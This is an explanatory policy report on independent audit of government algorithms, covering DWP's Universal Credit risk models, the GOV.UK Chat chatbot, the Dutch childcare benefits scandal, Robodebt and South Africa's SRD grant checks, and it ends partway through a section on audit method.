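# Independent testing of algorithms in public services: external audit and national AI safety institutes

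## What does it mean to test a government algorithm independently?

Governments use algorithms to pick out benefit claims for checking, match faces and answer questions from the public. A public-service algorithm is a rule set or statistical model that a public body uses to make or support decisions about people. The department that runs the algorithm usually checks it itself. In an independent test, by contrast, neither the algorithm's owner nor its supplier controls the questions, methods or published findings.

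The simplest public-service algorithm is a fixed rule that people write and a computer applies. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, England's exam regulator calculated A-level grades with a formula that used schools' past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The National Audit Office, which audits central government in the UK, classes that formula as a traditional algorithm. Its auditors are used to such algorithms because they can usually read the rules.

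Machine learning is harder for them because the software derives its own rules from past data, and people may struggle to interpret the result. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model to score risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record of December 2025, the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion.

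A face matcher compares two photographs and returns a score for how alike they are. A police force might use one to compare faces from a street camera with photographs on a watchlist, and stop people whose score passes a set level.

GOV.UK Chat is a newer kind of system, a chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, launched it in a phone app in May 2026. By then, some 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Claude, a general-purpose language model, writes the answers. It is made by Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). GDS maintains that the chatbot makes no decisions. That is true in a narrow sense, but someone who reads a wrong answer about childcare support may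 still fail to apply for it.

DWP built its risk score in-house for one task, checking Universal Credit advances. GDS uses Claude, a model it did not train and that people worldwide use for other purposes. A laboratory that tests Claude learns something about every product that contains it, but nothing about DWP's risk score.

### The model and the system

The model is the component that turns inputs into a score, a label or text. The system is the model together with its data, thresholds, software, staff and procedures, as a real service uses them.

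GOV.UK Chat has many components besides its main model. The official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the pilot version of October 2025. A filter cut more than 700,000 pages of government content to about 100,000, mainly to keep out personal data. A second model, from Amazon, searched those pages for relevant passages. Claude classified the question and wrote the answer, and a further check assessed the answer's tone and quality before the user saw it. A fixed rule also rejected any question with 16 digits in a row, on the assumption that they were a card number. Even if Claude did its part perfectly, the answer could still be wrong because the search had fetched the wrong page.

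With a risk score, much depends on where the department sets the threshold for high risk. A lower threshold lets the same model catch more fraud, but it also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system flags. Results can also depend on how staff respond to a flag. DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group and does not tell employees which ones came from the model, so that the flag does not sway them. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which comprises the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, calls this wider arrangement the "decision architecture".

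Descriptions of what happens after an algorithm flags a claim also need careful wording. In October 2026, DWP told an MP in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review. These statements can both be true, since a review by staff is different from a fraud investigation. Examining the model alone would not show which of the two a flag leads to.

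### Evaluation, audit and certification

Evaluation means measuring what a model or system does by running tests and recording the results. The Government Digital Service does a lot of this. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team scores the chatbot on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, partly by having a language model grade the answers and partly by having experts read the logs.

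DWP also evaluates its Advances model, and reports that it is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Suppose, for example, that 4 in every 100 randomly chosen requests are fraudulent. If the model triples that rate, 12 in every 100 requests it flags are fraudulent, and the other 88 come from people who have done nothing wrong. Measurement alone cannot settle whether that is good enough, because somebody has to choose the criterion.

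The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, such as a law, a policy or a contract. The definition comes from ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of a standard that took effect in 2026. An audit ends with a finding on whether the organisation meets the criteria.

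Many people use the word "audit" more loosely. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum applies it to any assessment of an algorithmic system, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a law requiring an "audit" may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. This loose usage lets a department that has only measured its own model announce that it has audited it.

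Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system has met a set standard. It needs a standard to exist, and in 2022 the regulators found few that anyone could test an algorithm against. It also goes out of date quickly. DWP retrains its Advances model when performance drops or when its own checks find statistical disparities between groups, and a certificate for the old version would not show that the new one is sound. ANSI, the American standards body, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifiable standards, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified organisation may still run a model that makes bad predictions.

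### Three kinds of audit

The regulators' paper sorts audits by how deeply the auditor examines the system. A governance audit checks documents and procedures to see whether the organisation has the policies it needs and follows them. An empirical audit studies the algorithm's inputs and outputs. A technical audit inspects the data, the source code and the method.

For the Advances model, a governance auditor would ask for the impact assessments, then check that staff receive flagged and control cases mixed together and actually investigate each one. An empirical auditor would compare how often the model flags honest people in different groups. On a shopping site, researchers can do this by inventing customers and watching how the site treats them. An invented benefit claim would look a lot like fraud, so here the auditor would need the department's records or a copy of the model to run.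 A technical auditor would examine the training data. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, so if staff once looked harder at some groups than at others, the model's scores may reflect that.

An empirical audit can show that a problem exists, but generally not why. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum suggests that regulators might use one as a first step before a technical audit. Technical audits take time and skill, and they require access that owners are often reluctant to give. Governance audits require the least from the owner, but on their own they provide the weakest evidence of what happens to claimants, because a department's documents can all be in order even when its model makes errors.

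### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out, but AI researchers and ISO define the categories differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, follows the AI researchers' usage, in which an organisation's staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and third-party auditors have no contract with the organisation. ISO defines a first-party audit as one conducted by the organisation or on its behalf. A second party is someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer checking a supplier, and third parties include certification bodies and government agencies.

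When a department hires a consultant to check its own model, AI researchers call the consultant a second-party auditor, while ISO calls them a first-party auditor. ISO classes a certification body under contract to the firm it certifies as a third party, but the researchers would class it as a second party.

Some cases are clear under either scheme. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis*, in which the department examines its own Advances model, is first-party work. ProPublica, an American news organisation, was a third party when it analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But the labels have commercial value, and people apply them too broadly. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, funded an academic study of its own product, and several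 of its employees co-wrote the study. The company then marketed it as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter.

Six kinds of body might do the testing:

- Audit offices, whose formal name is supreme audit institutions, are a state's external auditors; the Netherlands Court of Audit is one.
- Regulators enforce particular laws and can often demand evidence, as the UK's data protection regulator can with tests on an organisation's premises.
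- Measurement laboratories, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, put products from many suppliers through the same tests.
- AI safety institutes are state bodies that mostly test frontier models, and the UK's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- Private firms, from large consultancies to small specialists, test for clients who pay them.
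- Researchers, a group that takes in academics, journalists and campaigners, choose their own targets and usually work without the owner's help.

### Independence in five parts

Audit offices have long had to stay independent of the governments they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI policy has neglected what older fields know about third-party oversight. One source of that knowledge is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), eight principles that the world association of audit offices first endorsed in 2007. The parts useful for algorithms can be put as five questions, and an outsider can check the answer to each.

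1. Who chooses the questions and the methods? Audit offices should be free from direction in selecting what to audit. The place to check is the contract or the terms of reference.
2. Who pays? Under the declaration, the government of the day should not control an audit office's resources, and the legislature should see that it has enough. For other testers, the thing to look for is whether the owner's money pays for this test, or might pay for the next one.
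3. Who grants access to data and code? Audit offices should have "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access". The public has nothing like it: in its record of the Advances model DWP withheld the architecture, the datasets and the scale of use, citing an exemption in freedom of information law.
4. Who decides on publication? The tester should settle both the content and the timing. A report may otherwise stay with management, or reach the public only as a summary.
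5. Who can act on the result? A regulator may be able to enforce, and an audit office can report to parliament and follow up. People who spoke to the UK regulators in 2022 complained that audits sometimes lead to too little action, particularly because those affected have no route to redress.

These do not all matter equally. If the owner controls the questions or the publication, the test is not independent, whoever pays for it. Money and access affect independence less directly. A tester who hopes for next year's contract may ask easier questions, and one who gets no data can ask only superficial ones. When the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into the Advances model, it relied partly on DWP's own fairness assessment and assurances from other organisations (IMA, 2026). The power to act is separate from independence, because a wholly independent test may not lead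 to any changes.

INTOSAI concedes that state institutions cannot be completely independent, and that no audit office meets every provision in its declaration.

### Three hard cases

The table gives the usual answers for three testers whose independence is open to argument. A contract or a statute can change them.

| | Consultant hired by the department | Testing unit in the same government | Journalist with leaked files |
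|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The department, through the contract | The unit and the owner, by agreement | The journalist, within what the files contain |
| Money | The department | The same government | The news organisation |
| Access | The department, often generously | The owner, as a colleague | Nobody; the source picked the files |
| Publication | The department | The owner, the unit or a minister | The editor |
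| Action | The department | The owner, unless a minister steps in | Nobody directly |

Consultants tend to have good access to the algorithms they audit but disclose little of what they find. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote the survey of auditors, told Marketplace that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while third-party auditors publish but have the least access. It may help if someone other than the algorithm's owner commissions the audit. The UK's financial regulator, for example, can commission a report from a "skilled person" on a firm it supervises, so the consultant doesn't answer to the firm. A department that hires its own consultant could achieve some of this independence by giving up, in the contract, its say over the questions and the release of the report, though few departments have an obvious reason to do so.

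It is harder to judge whether the government's own testing unit is independent. Before GDS released GOV.UK Chat, it had AISI try to break the safeguards. Both belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the DSIT record, GDS says only that the tests highlighted the chatbot's overall resilience and that nobody can guarantee every attempt to get round its safeguards will fail. This is useful, and AISI's specialists were probably better at the job than most consultants would have been. But GDS was summarising tests of its own chatbot, and the tests covered misuse, not how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question about tax. A tester can be part of the state and still be independent, as audit offices are. The law protects their right to choose what they examine and to publish their findings, and a testing unit's independence should be judged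 by whether it has the same protections.

The journalist has the most freedom to choose questions and publish findings, but is in the worst position on nearly everything else. A leak can include code that no outsider would otherwise see, but the source chose what to copy, and the journalist may be unable to confirm that the department still runs that version. The leaked files may also leave out the threshold for flagging a case and what staff do after a case is flagged.

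It also matters whether outsiders receive raw data or only someone else's conclusions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* drew on an 11-page internal assessment that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law. DWP's analysts had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Outsiders could interpret the findings independently and dispute that conclusion, but the department had designed the test, and they could not rerun the analysis or add a group that DWP had left out.

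## Why should a department not be left to check its own algorithms?

The case for outside testing is an argument with four premises:

1. A fault in a public-service algorithm can harm many people at once.
2. Those people often cannot see what caused the harm, or contest it.
3. The department that owns the algorithm has reasons not to look for faults, or not to publish the ones it finds.
4. An outsider with access would find faults that the owner misses or hides.

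The argument depends heavily on its last premise, that an outsider would do better, because someone could accept that departments are poor judges of their own work and still doubt this. Cases from the Netherlands, Australia and the UK test all four premises.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles afterwards. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model, trained on past cases, to score applications and pick the riskiest for a manual check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials checking applications could see that one had scored high, but not why.

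The consequences of a check did more damage than the score. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of families because they used the same childcare agency. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents had been wronged.

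In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one such group and should compensate the parents. Managers set her advice aside, and MPs did not learn of it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the same affair, which involved 232 families, and also recommended compensation, but the authority did not pay for years. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely.

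Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent MPs forced the disclosure of most of the rest. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, which has legal powers to demand records, found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021.

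### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to find overpaid benefits. Working-age benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. It treated any excess as undeclared income unless the person proved otherwise.

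Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule would treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and they would have to repay money they had been entitled to.

Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015, and the online version started in September 2016. *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party, says the government expected to recover A$1.7 billion over five years. Automation raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. People had to find payslips from years earlier to clear themselves, and some paid because they couldn't find them.

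In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had unlawfully raised a debt against one recipient, Deanna Amato, by averaging her income. The court approved a class action settlement in June 2021. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law. A private law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department left that advice in draft. The commission recommended that officials who leave legal advice in draft be required to record their reasons within three months.

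The commission made two other recommendations about checking algorithms. It asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, under which departments would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

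The government accepted both measures. Its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but rejected a further proposal to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents. Progress on the audit body has been slow. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed both as "ongoing" that November. A public consultation ran until 15 January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department published a summary of it, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), in August. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

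Three years after the commission reported, Australia still had no general auditor of automated decisions. On 7 September 2026 an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill to enact the two recommendations. She told parliament that the government had accepted them but not implemented them, in remarks quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Her statement, *Establishing a legislated, mandatory framework for ADM* (2026), described a newer failure, in which an algorithm made the final decision on older people's aged care funding for most of a year. Staff could not override its mistakes, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation.

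### DWP's Advances model

Nobody has shown that DWP's Advances model caused harm on the Dutch or Australian scale, but its history matters because outsiders needed so long to learn how it treats different groups.

The model dates from 2021. Online applications for advances were easy to abuse, and the National Audit Office had reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months. DWP at first said it had no plans to publish the results of its machine learning trials, because fraudsters could use them (ministerial answer in *Universal Credit*, Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record). The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, asked for yearly reports on how such tools affect vulnerable claimants. DWP mentioned a fairness analysis in its annual report but did not publish it, as the Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves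 many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

The charity then obtained the 11 pages that Computer Weekly wrote about. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, the committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. A fuller assessment appeared on 17 July 2025.

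DWP's analysis covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group and the largest group of its kind, DWP compared how often the model referred a request as high-risk and how often an employee then refused payment, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means the two groups' rates were the same.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
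| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for people over 65 is startling but uncertain, because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The figures for ages 55 to 65 are more troubling. The model referred these claimants nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals were correct little more than half as often. It also referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups, so it sent more than twice the share of non-UK nationals' legitimate requests for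 checking.

DWP argues that equal rates are the wrong goal for a fraud model. It says that fraud is not evenly spread, and that fraudsters invent their circumstances, so a false claim may resemble claims from an honest group. It therefore checks whether the two ratios move in the same direction. For older claimants and non-UK nationals they did not, and DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It promised to retrain the model, but judged the concerns about discrimination "minimal" and kept using it.

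Under the same-direction rule, DWP scored the result for couples as good because both their ratios are below 1. Yet the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal. This gap in accuracy is wider than the one for ages 55 to 65, which the department treated as a problem. An outside statistician might well have chosen a different rule.

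DWP's testing was also incomplete because age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that it could measure. Too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions, so the assessment has no results for race or sex, and reported illness is only a loose guide to disability. Amnesty International argued in evidence that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

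Trendall also reported the first figures on the model's results. Over three years, it directly saved less than £5 million by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP would not say whether that exceeds what the model cost. When the department finally published a transparency record for the model, it redacted 17 fields. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the department had also gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

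### The test on Targeted Case Reviews

The same questions now apply to a second model, which concerns people who already receive Universal Credit. In a Targeted Case Review, DWP checks whether an existing claimant is getting the right amount, as the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice charity, explains in *Targeted Case Review*. More is at stake than with an advance, since a review can affect a household's regular income. Researchers at York Law School studied the reviews with the charity and published their report, *Millions Reviewed*, in September 2026.

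In December 2024 a minister told parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 DWP was running a live test of a model for that purpose, under criteria it keeps confidential. It told IBTimes UK that staff will make all decisions. The minister's answer may have been accurate in 2024, but anyone who relied on it had no way of knowing when it stopped being accurate.

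MPs have had little more success. In the question that DWP answered in October 2026, an MP also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer published by UK Parliament contains none of these rates, and instead covers the extra counter-fraud staff, the savings target of £14.6 billion and the overall rate of benefit fraud.

### How well do the premises stand up?

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal leave little doubt that an algorithm can spread an error much further than a careless official, who can harm only the people in a caseload. Robodebt's instruction to divide by 26 affected hundreds of thousands of people. The evidence from DWP is weaker. Flagged requests that staff approved had a median delay of one day, which is a nuisance for someone without money but not a catastrophe. However, that figure leaves out honest people whose requests staff refused, and the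 statistics count those people as correctly detected frauds.

The cases also support the claim that people cannot see or contest the cause. Some Robodebt recipients challenged their debts and won. Terry Carney, a law professor then sitting on the appeals tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. But the agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not use the ruling. At DWP, the employee who reviews a request does not know whether the model sent it, and so cannot tell the claimant. Individuals also cannot observe a pattern across groups. A 60-year-old whose advance arrives a day late has no way to learn that the model refers people of her age nearly three times as often.

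Officials can have reasons to avoid finding or admitting faults in their own algorithms without acting in bad faith. Once Robodebt's savings were in the budget, an official who accepted the legal advice would have had to give up those savings and explain why. Palmen's managers faced a bill for compensation. DWP's record is better, because its own analysts looked for disparities and found them. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, promised MPs that analysts outside the teams running the model would oversee the work, to standards set independently of those teams, as The Stack reported in *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. This guards against careless work but does less to ensure that results are published, because all these teams answer to the same permanent secretary. DWP released its results only after a charity and a committee of MPs had pressed for them.

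The evidence that outsiders find what owners miss is mixed. The Dutch data protection authority established how the tax authority had used nationality, but only seven years after the model came into use. The Dutch Ombudsman found serious wrongs in 2017 but could not force anyone to correct them. Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt the same year and failed to stop it. DWP found the disparities itself, and outsiders mainly got them published. These cases suggest that access and the power to publish matter at least as much as being an outsider.

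### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

A fraud check becomes less useful once fraudsters know what triggers it. Suppose a model gives weight to newly opened bank accounts. Fraudsters who learn this will use old accounts, while honest claimants carry on as before and make up a larger share of the people flagged. Disclosure could then make the model less effective and less fair. DWP's permanent secretary has warned MPs about publishing too much, and the department can point to large recent losses.

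This is a good reason to keep the inputs and thresholds from the public, but not from an auditor. Audit offices routinely handle confidential material. Departments can also publish results without revealing the inputs. In July 2025 DWP published ratios by age and nationality without naming the features that drive the score. It had once argued that publishing trial results would help fraudsters, so it probably withheld too much then, and outsiders have little means of checking whether it still does. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments may be "marking their own homework", because people have no route to challenge redactions in a transparency record, whereas they can complain and appeal when refused a document under freedom of information law.

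The objection hardly applies to algorithms that calculate what people owe. If the public had known that Robodebt divided annual income by 26, the people it wronged would have benefited most.

### Is an outside audit worth its cost?

Technical audits are slow, and their findings soon go out of date when a model is retrained. Fraud continues while a department waits for approval. The Advances model directly saves at most about £1.6 million a year, and a thorough annual audit could use up a noticeable part of that. An audit of a small council's scoring tool might cost more than the tool saves.

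Scrutiny should be proportionate, so a tool that affects a few hundred people for a day needs less than one that can cut the income of millions. Small savings weaken the case for the model as well as for the audit, since DWP has not shown that the Advances model pays for itself. The department's wider plans are much larger. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, it is spending around £70 million over three years on advanced analytics and hopes to save about £6.1 billion by 2030–31. One per cent of that budget would be £700,000, which would pay for a good deal of outside testing.

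Comparing the price of an audit with the cost of a disaster works best for systems that can stop payments or create debts on a large scale. Robodebt's refunds and settlement far exceed any auditor's fee. But supporters of audit overstate their case when they rely on this comparison, because most algorithms will never cause a disaster like Robodebt, and an audit might not have prevented that one.

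### Don't ministers and courts already answer for errors?

Ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do, and courts can strike down unlawful decisions. An auditor has no mandate from voters and usually cannot issue binding orders. On this view, a new body would add paperwork to a system that can already enforce accountability.

A South African ruling shows how much a court can do. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Automated checks compared applicants with government databases, such as those of taxpayers and people with unemployment insurance. Another check led to a refusal if more than R624, the threshold since August 2022, had gone into the applicant's bank account that month.

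The National Treasury vigorously defended these checks. It argued that public money is finite and that the state needs safeguards against fraud, waste and payments to the wrong people on a grant of this size. It also argued that no other method could establish people's income as reliably as the bank check, and that wrongly rejected applicants could appeal.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria agreed that safeguards are necessary but held that the government's were unreasonable and unconstitutional. The parties accepted that the databases were out of date. The bank check treated every deposit as income, even money the applicant was holding for somebody else. Appeals offered little protection, because applicants could not submit new evidence. Judge Leonard Twala found that the government was using the checks to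 limit spending by excluding eligible people. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million.

Approvals for the social grant fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), published by Wits University, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process. The process can be only part of the explanation, because the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350.

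So a court did examine an automated system closely and rule against it. But the applicants went to court in July 2023 and won in January 2025, and the judge gave the government leave to appeal that March (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether online-only applications shut out people without phones (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November, more than four and a half years after the online-only rules took effect (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends the lower court's order while it is pending.

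Courts also depend on the evidence that the parties bring them. The applicants in Pretoria relied on a university research unit's estimate that old data caused 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, to be wrongly rejected. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal they cited a database error rate of 33% and said that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. These estimates may be good, but they came from one side of a lawsuit. An independent test would have given the judges a measured error rate, and might have given the government one before it was sued.

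Dutch courts did worse. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years and reversed itself only in October 2019. Ministers answered for the scandal when the whole government resigned, but by then the parents had already lost their money. Audit can supply facts for both legal and political accountability earlier, when fewer people have been hurt, but it does not replace either.

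### Doesn't a human make the final decision?

DWP calls human review its "ultimate safeguard", and it takes more care than many organisations by keeping the reviews blind. Its reviewers do not seem to rubber-stamp referrals, since they refuse referred requests from older claimants much less often than those from younger ones. Australia's experience also supports the objection. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that removing the human element from Robodebt at the outset was "a key factor in the harm it did".

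Reviewers can correct a mistake about an individual only after the model has flagged that person, and being flagged can itself cause harm. DWP used to routinely suspend claims that its fraud detector flagged, but stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A reviewer who sees one case at a time also cannot tell whether the model refers one nationality twice as often as another.

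Some human reviews are also more useful than others. Dutch officials who reviewed the high-risk applications were given the score but not the reasons for it, which invites suspicion without providing a way to test it. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper from a New Zealand think tank, recommends that staff record their own judgement before they see an AI system's advice. In principle, DWP's blind review goes further. An outside auditor could check whether it works that way in a busy office, and whether the new test on case reviews has the same protection.

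### Would an external test have stopped Robodebt?

An auditor could have run a statistical test by obtaining the payslips for a few hundred cases and comparing the true debts with the ones that averaging produced. For people with uneven earnings, the test would have found large errors, nearly always in the government's favour. The agency would probably have promised clearer letters and replied that it had invited everyone to correct the figures.

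But the central fault was legal. Australian law tied the benefit to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and gave the government no power to demand money based on an average. A more accurate averaging formula would still have been unlawful. An auditor who looked only at error rates or bias could have recommended improvements to an unlawful scheme.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, published a report on the scheme. It criticised the letters and the lack of help for recipients, but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and did not address whether the scheme was legal. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It recommended placing a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the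 Ombudsman the same power to obtain information as the Auditor-General.

An external test could therefore have stopped Robodebt only if the auditor had asked what law authorised each debt, obtained the 2014 legal advice, and published the answer even if ministers objected. Those conditions are fairly demanding, but an auditor with the powers to meet them would have had a good chance of stopping the scheme in 2016, because the department's own lawyers had already answered the legal question.

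The audit body that the Royal Commission proposed may not have met the first condition, because its suggested remit covers technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use but does not mention legality. The commission dealt with legality separately, by asking that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. The Australian Government had put this into effect by November 2024, while the audit body was still pending. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which gives officials guidance on drafting, now also specifies that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under an Act.

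These changes make an exact repeat less likely. Carney, the former tribunal member, finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The reforms also rely largely on departments to check whether their own schemes are lawful. In 2014 a department was correctly advised that its plan was unlawful and went ahead anyway. Chaney's bill would prohibit unlawful automation outright, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An outsider would still need access to the legal advice to know when a department had broken that rule.

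## How is a public-service algorithm tested from outside?

As Robodebt shows, a tester has to choose the right question before asking for data. The tester then has to get access, find out which cases were really right or wrong, measure the errors, see what staff do with the output, and report the findings.

Suppose a model flags some of 100,000 benefit claims for review. Group A made 80,000 of the claims and group B made 20,000. In each group, 2% of claims are wrong, meaning that the claimant is getting more than the law allows.

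### Fixing the question and the criteria

Before anyone can test whether a model is fair, someone has to decide what would count as unfair. For example, a tester can use data to check whether the model flags correct claims more often in one group than in another, and by how much. The tester also has to define a wrong claim. An honest mistake about rent and a forged identity both lead to an overpayment, but a department may want to detect only the forgery.

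These choices should be written down before anyone sees results, together with the version of the model, the threshold and the size of gap that would count as a failure. Error can be measured in many ways, and an owner who can pick the measure afterwards will usually find one that makes the model look good. DWP's same-direction rule, under which the result for couples counted as good, shows how much a verdict can depend on the criterion. The tester can take limits from equality law or the department's own policies. Where neither gives a number, the tester could publish a proposed limit and let claimants' organisations object before the test starts.

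### Getting data and access

For every claim, the tester needs to know the score, the threshold in force that day, what staff decided and which group the claimant belongs to. It also helps to run the model, either as a copy or on the department's computers, because old logs show only what the model did with past claims. The tester can then try a different threshold, or change one detail of a claim and see whether the score changes.

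The tester should draw the sample from the complete list of claims. If the department picks the cases, it may unintentionally favor those with full paperwork, and the model will probably do better on those.

Data on group membership is often the hardest to get. Departments may never have asked claimants about ethnicity, or may have answers from fewer than half of them. The tester can survey the people in the sample or match them to another official record. Guessing ethnicity from names and postcodes is cheaper, but wrong guesses make the comparison less accurate and can hide a real gap between groups.

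### Finding out which claims were really wrong

A department's records of past investigations are a misleading source of true outcomes. Suppose group A has 1,600 wrong claims and the model flags 960 of them, or 60%. If staff investigate only flagged claims, the other 640 never enter the records, and the model appears to have caught 100% of the wrong claims.

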